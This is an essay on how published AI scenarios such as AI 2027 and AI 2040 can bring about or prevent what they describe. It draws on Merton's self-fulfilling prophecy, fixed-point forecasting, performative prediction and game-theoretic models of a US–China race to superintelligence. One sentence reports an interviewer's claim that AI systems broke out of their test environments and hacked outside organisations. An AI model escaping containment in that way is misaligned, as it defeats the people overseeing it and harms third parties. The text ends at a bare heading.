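# How published AI safety plans affect the labs, governments and investors they describe

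## What it means for a plan to change the world it describes

The readers of detailed plans and scenarios for advanced AI include the officials, executives and investors whose decisions the texts describe. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how American and Chinese projects might race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). His government appears in the story, and what he does after reading it makes the story slightly more or less likely to come true.

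A statement about people is reflexive when it can change what they do, and so change whether it is true. Statements about nature mostly lack this property. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not alter its orbit. The sociologist Merton drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained the idea with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent and well run. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and one Wednesday an unusual number of depositors come to withdraw their savings. The queue frightens other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank has failed. The false rumour has made itself true, and anyone who spread it can cite the failure as proof that they were right all along.

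A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. For example, an engineer might warn that a bridge will collapse under the winter's lorry traffic, so the town bans lorries and the bridge stands. Merton, in a footnote, called this a "suicidal prophecy". For a warning, this outcome is a success, though the engineer may have trouble getting credit for it.

Biggs's research survey *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) counts Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" (1957) as another name for Merton's idea. In the myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. His parents abandon him as a baby to prevent this, so he grows up not knowing his father and later kills him without realizing who he is. Merton required the belief to be false at the start, but often there is no clear fact for it to contradict. For example, when police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may be unclear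 whether the crowd was already violent. Biggs instead asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, such as the crowd going home if the police had held back. He also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the causation and think their belief merely reflected the facts.

That last condition is too strict for AI plans, whose authors may openly hope that readers will carry them out. A better, looser definition is that a forecast or plan is self-fulfilling to the extent that publishing it makes the described outcome more likely, and self-defeating to the extent that it makes the outcome less likely.

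### Nearcasts, forecasts and plans

Most of the argument about AI plans concerns a handful of texts. The earliest is a series that Holden Karnofsky began in 2022, when he was helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, Karnofsky notes that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. Whether the leading developers should slow down or hurry, for example, depends on whether the greater danger is badly built AI or a hostile rival. A funder who is unsure which is greater will struggle to act. To get around this, Karnofsky proposes nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. He took the word from "nowcasting", a term for estimating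 who would win an election if voters went to the polls today.

Karnofsky assumes one particular world so that the answers for it can serve as a baseline, and one can then ask how each expected difference would change them. Another reason is that the assumption fits best if transformative AI comes soon, which is also when thinking beforehand is most useful, because people will have the least time to think once events begin. He also hopes that repeating the exercise over the years will show how the conclusions shift as the world changes, though he does not rate this highly as a way of learning. In his own nearcast, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to believe it can build transformative AI within about a year, and it can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months of safety work without a competitor releasing something similar. Karnofsky chose this scenario partly because it is easy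 to picture, and he expects reality to differ, above all by changing less abruptly. However, a reader who forgets that the scenario is hypothetical will take it for a forecast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) has a much more urgent tone. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that the United States had to keep its lead over China.

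*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Its first author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also worked at OpenAI. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". *AI 2027* said that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aimed for predictive accuracy. In July 2026 the same group published a companion piece, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which instead sets out what they think should happen (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

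The group wants its plan to be self-fulfilling, and has every reason to hope that its forecast of a race will be self-defeating. The text clearly distinguishes prediction (what an author thinks will happen) from recommendation (what the author thinks should happen), but readers do not always notice the difference. Biggs observes that the social theories that move people to act, such as Marxism and neoclassical economics, tend to combine the two. He parodies the Marxist version as "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" A good deal of writing about AI could make the same claim about a technology.

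### Five routes from text to outcome

The simplest way for a plan to change the world it describes is to change what readers believe. A reader comes to think some event is likelier or nearer than before and acts on the new estimate, as the depositors did. The reader acts on the belief they take away, which may differ from the author's. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Many readers had evidently missed this. After one of the scenario's creators pushed back the date, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the scenario, complained in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that "we have been building our world around a fantasy" and reported that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled.

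A text can also matter without changing anyone's view of the technology, by giving people a shared expectation of what others will do. A widely read scenario can do this where each side's best move depends on the other's. Merton gives the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" move with a "defensive" one, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it on. Thin evidence is enough to start this because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. As Biggs points out, a depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses very little, while one who waits at a failing bank loses everything. A government will see its own position in much the same way if it accepts the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach superintelligence first and that the winner gains lasting dominance.

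Shared expectations can also sustain restraint. British drivers keep to the left because each expects the others to, and the arrangement works just as well when everyone understands this. An agreement between two governments to go slowly would similarly need each to expect the other to keep to it.

A third route is through money and talent. Investors who expect an industry to grow pay for its growth, and ambitious engineers move to industries they think will matter in the future. Biggs's purest case is Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston in 1920. Ponzi promised 50 per cent in 45 days from trading postal reply coupons, but he never attempted that business and paid early investors out of later deposits. Each person he paid told friends. The sums invested quadrupled every month, and in July about 20,000 people put money in. Belief in high returns produced high returns for a while, but this could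 not last because the scheme earned nothing. Money invested in AI because of a forecast may or may not produce the expected profits, but it buys chips, data centres and researchers, which make more capable systems more likely even if the forecast was poorly founded.

A published plan can also influence events by serving as a ready-made template, because an official who needs an answer quickly will reach for one that already exists. In *AI 2027* the White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leader. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. In a real crisis those options would already be on paper. Vocabulary can have the same effect. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo described how *AI 2040* presents the choices before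 American presidential candidates as a flowchart of plans named by letter. A candidate who adopted those names would also adopt *AI 2040*'s list of choices. This kind of influence does not depend on persuasion, since people can borrow an option from a scenario they find absurd.

The last route is justification, in which an actor cites the text to support something the actor already wanted. Biggs raises this possibility about Merton's main subject, racial discrimination in the United States. Merton argued that white Americans underfunded Black schools because they believed Black children were less intelligent, and that the bad schools then produced results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was largely a rationalisation of hatred and fear. He tests this by asking whether the schools would have received the money if only the belief had changed. The same test applies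 to a minister who cites an AI race as the reason for dropping a regulation. If the minister would have dropped it anyway, the scenario only provided a justification. A justification can still sometimes persuade a doubtful colleague or help get a budget approved, so this route can have real effects, though probably small ones.

### Telling influence from foresight

If a plan comes true, publishing it may have helped cause the outcome. The authors may also have correctly predicted events that would have happened anyway. Or they may have been close to people who were already building that future, so that the plan and the outcome have a common origin. These explanations can all be partly right at once, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside, which is known as the identification problem.

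Merton's own example, a bank run, shows how easily one can mistake an accurate prediction for a self-fulfilling one. Biggs's review of the statistical work on American bank runs before federal deposit insurance found that runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Researchers studying the panic of 1893 could not distinguish the banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened from those that never suspended them. In the Chicago panic of 1932, which Biggs identifies as the setting of Merton's story, the banks that failed had differed from the survivors before the panic began, so many of the depositors who queued may have been right to fear for their money.

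In his 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo predicted $100 million training runs, chain-of-thought (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) and sweeping controls on chip exports. He got some of the dates wrong. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, he expected the export controls in mid-2024, but the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. He probably foresaw these developments by following trends well, since it would take strong evidence to show that a blog post had brought on federal export controls.

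A common origin is harder to rule out for the later texts. *AI 2027* drew on experience at OpenAI, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also draws on conversations with experts at the leading American AI companies. If one of those companies later does what a scenario describes, it may be carrying out intentions that the scenario's writers had heard about from the inside. Warnings raise the opposite problem. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, either the warning worked or it was mistaken, and the evidence is usually weaker than for a fulfilled prediction because there is no event to examine.

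Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a plan had an effect, and timing is the easiest to check. It is better for ruling out influence than for establishing it. Anything that began before a plan came out cannot be an effect of its publication, although a plan's ideas can spread earlier. *AI 2027* went through about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people before its release. When something happens after publication, the timing is only weak evidence that the plan caused it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that after *AI 2040* appeared, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that government should be able to slow AI development, which he found encouraging. But his interviewer mentioned that, also in July 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and that alone might lead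 an employee to sign.

A clear record that a powerful person has read a plan is better evidence of its influence, but such records are rarer. In an interview released on 21 May 2025, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Six days earlier, Douthat had released *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo. Vance's statement establishes that he read the scenario, but not what reading it changed.

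To judge whether a plan changed what a reader did, we need to know what the reader intended beforehand. Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out. Brundage's *Emergency blog post* lists discouraging overregulation and a commitment to American leadership in AI among the themes of Vance's speech. Fortune (2025), covering the summit, already described the two countries as being in "an AI arms race". In September 2026, Vance was rejecting calls to slow AI down, according to *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026). His public position was therefore similar before and after the scenario came out. *AI 2027* may have hardened that position, or softened views he has not stated publicly, but on this record it explains little.

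The strongest evidence that a belief changed behaviour is a comparison with a similar case where the belief was absent. Merton's example was white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. In industries where the unions admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, so exclusion had been causing the behaviour used to justify it. For *AI 2027*, there is no comparable Washington in which it was never published. A partial substitute is to check whether a policy contains details found in only one text. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) links to half a dozen other proposals for handling very rapid AI progress, including *Situational Awareness* and the White House's action plan. A policy of staying ahead of China could have come from more than one of these, or from none, but a treaty under which the US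 and China made all their AI research public would point much more narrowly to *AI 2040*.

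## What formal theory says about forecasts that people react to

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can be right, and not only by luck, even when readers react to it. The difficulty is that if a forecaster corrects a number to allow for the reaction, readers will react to the corrected number too, so the corrections could go on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered economic forecasts, such as price forecasts. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which may lead voters to support the candidate who is ahead or the one who is behind.

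One alternative to repeatedly correcting a forecast for people's reactions is to find a forecast that remains correct after everyone has read it and reacted. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the reaction function, which gives the actual outcome for each forecast that someone might publish. At least one fixed point exists if the reaction function is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if forecasts and outcomes stay within the same bounded range.

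The proof is short when the forecast is a single number. Suppose an event must happen between 0 and 240 months from now. If the forecaster publishes 0, the event cannot happen earlier than forecast, so the outcome minus the forecast is zero or more. If the forecaster publishes 240, the event cannot happen later than forecast, so the difference is zero or less. Because the difference cannot jump as the forecast rises from 0 to 240, it must equal zero for at least one forecast. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from a theorem in topology that the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved decades earlier.

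### An invented forecast of when AI arrives

The self-consistent forecast can lie a long way from the truth as it stood before anyone published. Here is an invented example. Readers expect transformative AI in 96 months. They are wrong, and if nobody tells them anything it will arrive in 60. A respected forecaster then publishes a forecast of F months, and the reaction moves the arrival to

T = 60 + k(F − 96).

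The number k is how many months the arrival moves for each month of difference between the forecast and what readers expected. Its size and sign give the strength and direction of the reaction.

In the first case, k = 0.5, and an early forecast attracts money and engineers that speed up development. The forecaster privately and correctly believes that AI would arrive in 60 months if the forecast had no effect, and publishes 60. That is 36 months sooner than readers expected, which brings arrival forward by 18 months, so AI comes in 42. Publishing 42 would also be wrong, because AI would then come in 33. Only F = 24 is self-consistent. It is 72 months sooner than readers expected, which brings arrival forward by 36 months, from 60 to 24.

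With k = −0.5, a forecast that AI will arrive early alarms people into slowing down. Publishing a forecast of 60 months delays AI to 78 months, and critics will say that the forecaster raised a false alarm. The self-consistent forecast, which remains accurate after it is published, is 72 months.

In both cases the forecaster started with a correct estimate and made it wrong by publishing it. Someone who later compares the forecast with the outcome will see an error of 18 months and may well conclude that the forecaster misjudged the technology. Knowing that a correct forecast exists helps little, because the forecaster has to know k to find it. A forecaster who is unsure even of the sign of k has to choose between 24 and 72 months.

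In the first case, a forecaster who cares only about being right will publish 24, and AI will then arrive three years sooner than if the forecaster had kept quiet.

### When no correct forecast exists

Both of the 1954 conditions matter. If k = 1, the formula becomes T = F − 36, and AI arrives three years before any date the forecaster names. There is no fixed point because the outcome is unbounded. If some physical limit prevents AI from arriving in less than 6 months, the outcome is bounded again and there is a fixed point at 6 months, so the forecaster can be right only by predicting the earliest possible date.

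If people's reaction changes abruptly at some threshold, every single-number forecast can be wrong. Suppose governments will impose a moratorium if a respected forecast falls below 48 months, and will otherwise do nothing. AI arrives in 84 months with the moratorium and in 40 without it. Any forecast below 48 months is too early because it triggers the moratorium, and any forecast of 48 or more is too late because it doesn't. The forecaster could still truthfully say "40 months without a moratorium, 84 with one", which may be more useful than a single number.

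Continuity is a reasonable approximation for Simon's elections, because a small change in a poll only slightly changes the overall vote of millions of people with different opinions. It is much less reasonable for AI plans, because a few of their readers can act on a very large scale, and some of those readers' decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a president signs an order. The 1954 result is therefore least reliable for the most influential readers.

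Grunberg and Modigliani required a forecast to prove correct if people believed it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, applied the same requirement to a market economy under uncertainty, where a forecast can only be correct statistically. He found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

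*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a far more optimistic result. It proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the moratorium example because the paper uses a different standard of accuracy. Under that standard, which draws on outcome indistinguishability, a forecaster succeeds if no test from a chosen set can tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones. This is sensible for forecasters who make thousands of predictions, such as lenders or hospitals, but less useful for predicting the arrival of transformative AI, which will happen once.

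### When there are several

So far each extra month in the forecast has had the same effect. Real reactions are more likely to be S-shaped: hardly anyone responds to a small change in a distant forecast, many people respond once it crosses into the range they can plan for, and after that few are left to respond. Another invented function of this kind is

T = 24 + 72 / (1 + e^(−(F − 60)/6)).

The model has three fixed points, or forecasts that come true if everyone believes them, at about two, five and eight years. If everyone expects AI in two years, they invest enough to get it by then. If everyone expects it in eight, they invest elsewhere and it takes eight.

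The middle forecast, 60 months, is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 54 months instead, the expected outcome moves to 43. If the forecaster then publishes 43, it moves to 28, and further revisions settle near 24. A forecaster who starts at 66 ends up near 96 by the same process, so a one-year difference in the first forecast leads to a six-year difference in the outcome.

All three forecasts would prove correct, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy. The choice partly determines the outcome, and it has to be made on some other ground, such as which future would be better. Merton's bank example likewise has two fixed points, survival and failure.

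### Performative prediction

Computer scientists returned to the problem because people now routinely act on the predictions of machine-learning systems. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the subject its modern form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their standard example is a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and charges more interest to cover the risk. The higher payments make default more likely. The bank then trains a new model on the results, sets new rates, and changes borrowers' behaviour again.

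A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model back. This is the fixed point of 1954 in a new setting. Perdomo and colleagues also asked something that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had left open, which is whether a forecaster who simply keeps correcting past errors will ever reach it. They proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

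ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the penalty for error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how much the slope of that penalty changes when the data change. If a forecaster predicts one number and the penalty is the square of the error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is met only if the outcome moves by less than one month for each month of change in the forecast.

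The invented example with k = −0.5 meets this condition. Successive forecasts run 60, 78, 69 and 73.5 months, approaching 72. With k = −1.5 a self-consistent forecast still exists, at 81.6 months, but successive forecasts run 60, 114, 33 and 154.5, moving further from it each time. A conscientious forecaster will therefore look incompetent if the public overreacts to every revision. AI forecasters also cannot wait for transformative AI to arrive, note the error and try again. They can only revise in response to earlier signs, such as spending on data centres, which previous forecasts may have influenced.

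Even a stable forecast need not be the best one. It is the best forecast given the reaction it caused, but a different forecast might have caused a better reaction. The bank might lose less money overall if it charged risky borrowers lower rates and more of them managed to repay. It would not learn this by retraining on data from borrowers who paid the high rates. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss, once its own effects are included, performatively optimal. They showed that stable and optimal models are close when reactions are weak, but the two can differ a good deal when reactions are strong.

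"Optimal" here still means optimal for the forecaster, which may not be what the borrowers would prefer. The same applies to AI forecasts. In the example with k = 0.5, a society that wants time to prepare is better off with a forecast of 96 months, which leaves the arrival at 60, than with a perfectly accurate forecast of 24. Considering only a single forecast, this is an argument for lying, but a forecaster who lies regularly will soon lose the readers they want to influence.

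### Rivals who read the same text

So far this section has treated the public as a crowd. A simple game between two governments shows how far a text must shift each government's expectations of the other to start a race. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives the payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | The other restrains itself | The other races |
|---|---|---|
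| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each side likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back, which makes this an assurance game. The game has two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, because in either case neither side gains by changing course alone.

Suppose restraint is worth 4 to a government if the other side also restrains itself and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 if the other side restrains itself and 2 if it races. If p is the probability that the other side will restrain itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore worth more only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.75 restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, but at p = 0.6 restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. A widely read text that lowers both governments' estimates of p from 0.75 to 0.6 will therefore start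 a race without changing anyone's opinion of the technology, and will afterwards seem to have predicted it. Publicity matters because a bestseller changes both governments' beliefs and each knows that the other has read it, whereas a secret memo changes only one government's belief.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which exceeds the 4p from restraint for every probability p. A government will therefore race whatever it expects its rival to do, either to take advantage of the rival's restraint or to protect itself. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 2 when they could have had 4. No text about the other side's intentions can change what either side does.

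### Fear of the other side's fear

In an assurance game, what one side expects depends on what it thinks the other side expects. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to this problem and called it the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

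Schelling wanted to know whether two sides' fears of being attacked could reinforce each other until a small doubt grew into a large chance of attack. In his simplest model, rational players hold back below a certain level of doubt and both attack above it, so the fears do not build up gradually. He got a gradual build-up by giving each side a warning system that sometimes raises false alarms. A side that becomes quicker to respond to an alarm is more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to become quicker too.

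The payoffs above show how an AI scenario could have this effect. Suppose Washington is 90 per cent sure that Beijing has no wish to race for its own sake. A scenario is then published in which America races. Officials in Washington think it is nonsense, but they see a 40 per cent chance that Beijing has taken it as a guide to American intentions and will race in self-defence. The probability that Beijing restrains itself is now 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, which is below the two-thirds Washington needs to restrain itself too. Washington therefore races, even though its officials didn't believe the scenario or think Beijing was aggressive.

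The fear Schelling described can arise over a weapon that does not exist, much as American fears of a "missile gap" did around 1960. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the worry that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures would defeat such efforts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

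In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that the great powers deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the threat would deter only governments that already expected sabotage. Publishing the proposal is therefore part of carrying it out. The plan is also risky, because a government unaware of the threat could provoke an attack without realizing it.

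### Which game is AI?

All this matters only if AI is an assurance game, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Many advocates of racing assume the opposite. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose them, reconstruct their view as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. These payoffs rest on the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people do, would let its owner dominate everyone else.

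The best-known formal treatment sounds like support for the advocates but is in fact neutral. It is Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a slower rival thus raises the chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

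(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

that is, if the extra chance of the prize is worth more than the danger. If it is worth less, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

We can use this to work out how much trust restraint requires. Call the left-hand side g. A country that accelerates gains g whatever its rival does. It loses c only if the rival is holding back, because otherwise both countries bear that loss already. Restraint is therefore at least as good as accelerating if the probability that the rival holds back is at least g/c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, g is 2. If c is 3, the required probability is two-thirds, as in the invented game above. If c is 1, no probability is high enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

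A published text can change one or more of these quantities. *Situational Awareness* told its readers that the prize was enormous, which raises A − B. *AI 2027* described a race, which may lower each side's trust in the other, but it also described how the race could end in disaster, which raises c. If c rises from 3 to 4, the required probability falls from two-thirds to one half, and a government whose trust has dropped from 0.75 to 0.6 will still hold back. So the fact that a scenario describes a race doesn't show whether it makes a race more likely.

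Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also give reasons not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The more powerful the system, the more disastrous it would be to lose control of it, and control would be hardest to keep in a race. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in command of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. They conclude that racing alone is much less attractive than it looks, and that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

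Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the rival's chance of showing restraint is above one in nine, which is why they think imperfect inspections would be enough to support a treaty. But the payoffs are not measurements. A government that accepts the military advantage, and also trusts its engineers to keep control and its own forces to deter an attack, will still rank racing alone first.

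Katzke and Futerman note that a country could build superintelligence without provoking its rivals if they had not yet "woken up" to its importance, but that the country would then have no need to race. Writing about AI strategy that persuades rival governments that superintelligence will be decisive gives each of them a motive to race that it may have lacked.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for how dangerous AI must be for the dilemma to disappear. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control, and everyone loses D if it does not. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent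 if it is 99 times as bad. The heads of several AI companies have publicly put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more.

The post correctly stresses that the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the severity of losing still affects how much trust each side needs. Take a 20 per cent chance of disaster, D = 9 and W = 1. If losing to the rival has a payoff of −1, restraint is the better choice once the rival is 44 per cent likely to show restraint. If the payoff is −5, the rival must be 71 per cent likely to do so. Vivid writing about life under a victorious China cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make sufficient assurance very hard to get.

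A commenter on the post raised the better objection that zero may be the wrong value for restraint. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might fear dying before the cure arrives if there is a long pause, and accept a fair amount of risk to avoid one. The author replied that government officials do not yet think this way, though company bosses may.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that all players face the same kind of game. They let one country lead and measure the harm of losing control as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. Based on expert surveys, they assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find four "worlds". When the perceived harm is low, both countries race, and when it is very high, both pause whatever the other does. Between these is an assurance game. In the fourth world,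 the leader would rather pause, but the country behind takes the opportunity to race.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable countries, where a small lead usually decides the outcome, the formulas imply that mutual restraint becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only when that ratio exceeds about 8.9. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

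Roussel and colleagues emphasise that states act on the perceived cost, and argue that it has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit. This is weak evidence for the ratio their model depends on, because an official can worry about AI and sign a declaration but still think that losing to a rival would be worse. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, the direction of the result does not depend on this evidence, and other models give results in the same direction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, also finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

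### What a text reveals about who is ahead

Readers of scenarios also learn how close the race is. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that such information can be dangerous even when it is true. In their model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

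For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1.5, the formulas give a 25 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to 50 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 52 per cent if all capabilities are public. A team that discovers a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding competitors can increase the risk more than extra information does. With five teams and no information, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

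The small gap between 50 and 52 per cent is a reason for caution about the claim that secrecy is safer. Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can be safer when enmity is low. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains why. Public information makes teams compete harder if they learn they are close together and relax if they learn they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, publishing everyone's capabilities makes the world safer.

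The same factor appears in Roussel and colleagues' model. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it controls how reliably the more capable side wins. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the cost at which mutual restraint becomes stable from about 1.6 to about 0.8, and the cost at which a country would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2. A detailed scenario usually makes the path to superintelligence seem clearer than it is. If it makes readers more confident that a lead of a few months would be decisive, they will have more reason to race, whichever country is ahead in the scenario.

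### Dates, and rivals who respond

Most of these models have each country choose once, but governments can change course every year. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version in which the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives and ends the game. Let h be the chance that it arrives in a given round, and let C − F be how much more a country earns in the meantime from mutual restraint than from breaking away. If both countries commit to a fixed pace, restraint is stable when

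(h/(1 − h)) × (g − c) < C − F,

where g, as before, is the value of the extra chance of winning.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can therefore change what governments do. Suppose the prize outweighs the danger by 1 and restraint yields 0.5 more in the meantime. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the left-hand side is 0.11, which is below 0.5, so restraint holds. At 50 per cent it is 1, and restraint collapses. A forecast could thus end an agreement between two governments just by convincing both that AGI is near. If the danger outweighs the prize, however, governments racing for short-term profits have more reason to stop as the date approaches. So whether a short timeline encourages a race depends on whether its readers think the danger outweighs the prize.

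Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more basic objection to the usual models, in which neither country's choice affects the other's. They lower the racers' own payoffs from 2 to 1 for mutual racing, because of the risks, and from 4 to 3 for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a rival who holds back and better against one who races. Even the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would therefore favour racing. They do add that human extinction may be much worse than their numbers reflect.

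Their stronger argument is that a rival watches and responds. A country that races convinces its opponent that racing is necessary, and so may turn the doctrine of racing into "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They doubted that either side was truly racing in 2025. If they were right, there was still restraint to lose. The rival's response can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier invented game, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, if the rival restrains itself with probability 0.8 when it sees restraint and 0.2 when it sees a race, restraint is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.6.

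The gain disappears if the rival cannot see what is happening in time to respond. Abraham and colleagues therefore put most weight on ways for each country to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think such checks are feasible for superintelligence as long as building it requires enormous data centres, which satellites can observe. They concede that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

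## Experiments on how people respond to published expectations

Experiments can help show how strongly people react to a forecast and in which direction, which the formulas do not settle. A researcher can give different forecasts to randomly chosen groups and compare what they do. Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017), in *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, had 40 people play 180 rounds of a computer game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earns money but may burst it, losing the round's earnings. Messages suggested that the odds might soon get better or worse. The odds never systematically changed, but the messages affected how much risk people took and how much they earned. Nothing the players did affected the odds, so their reactions could not make the forecasts come true. In a market or an election, people's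 reactions can also change the outcome.

### A music chart turned upside down

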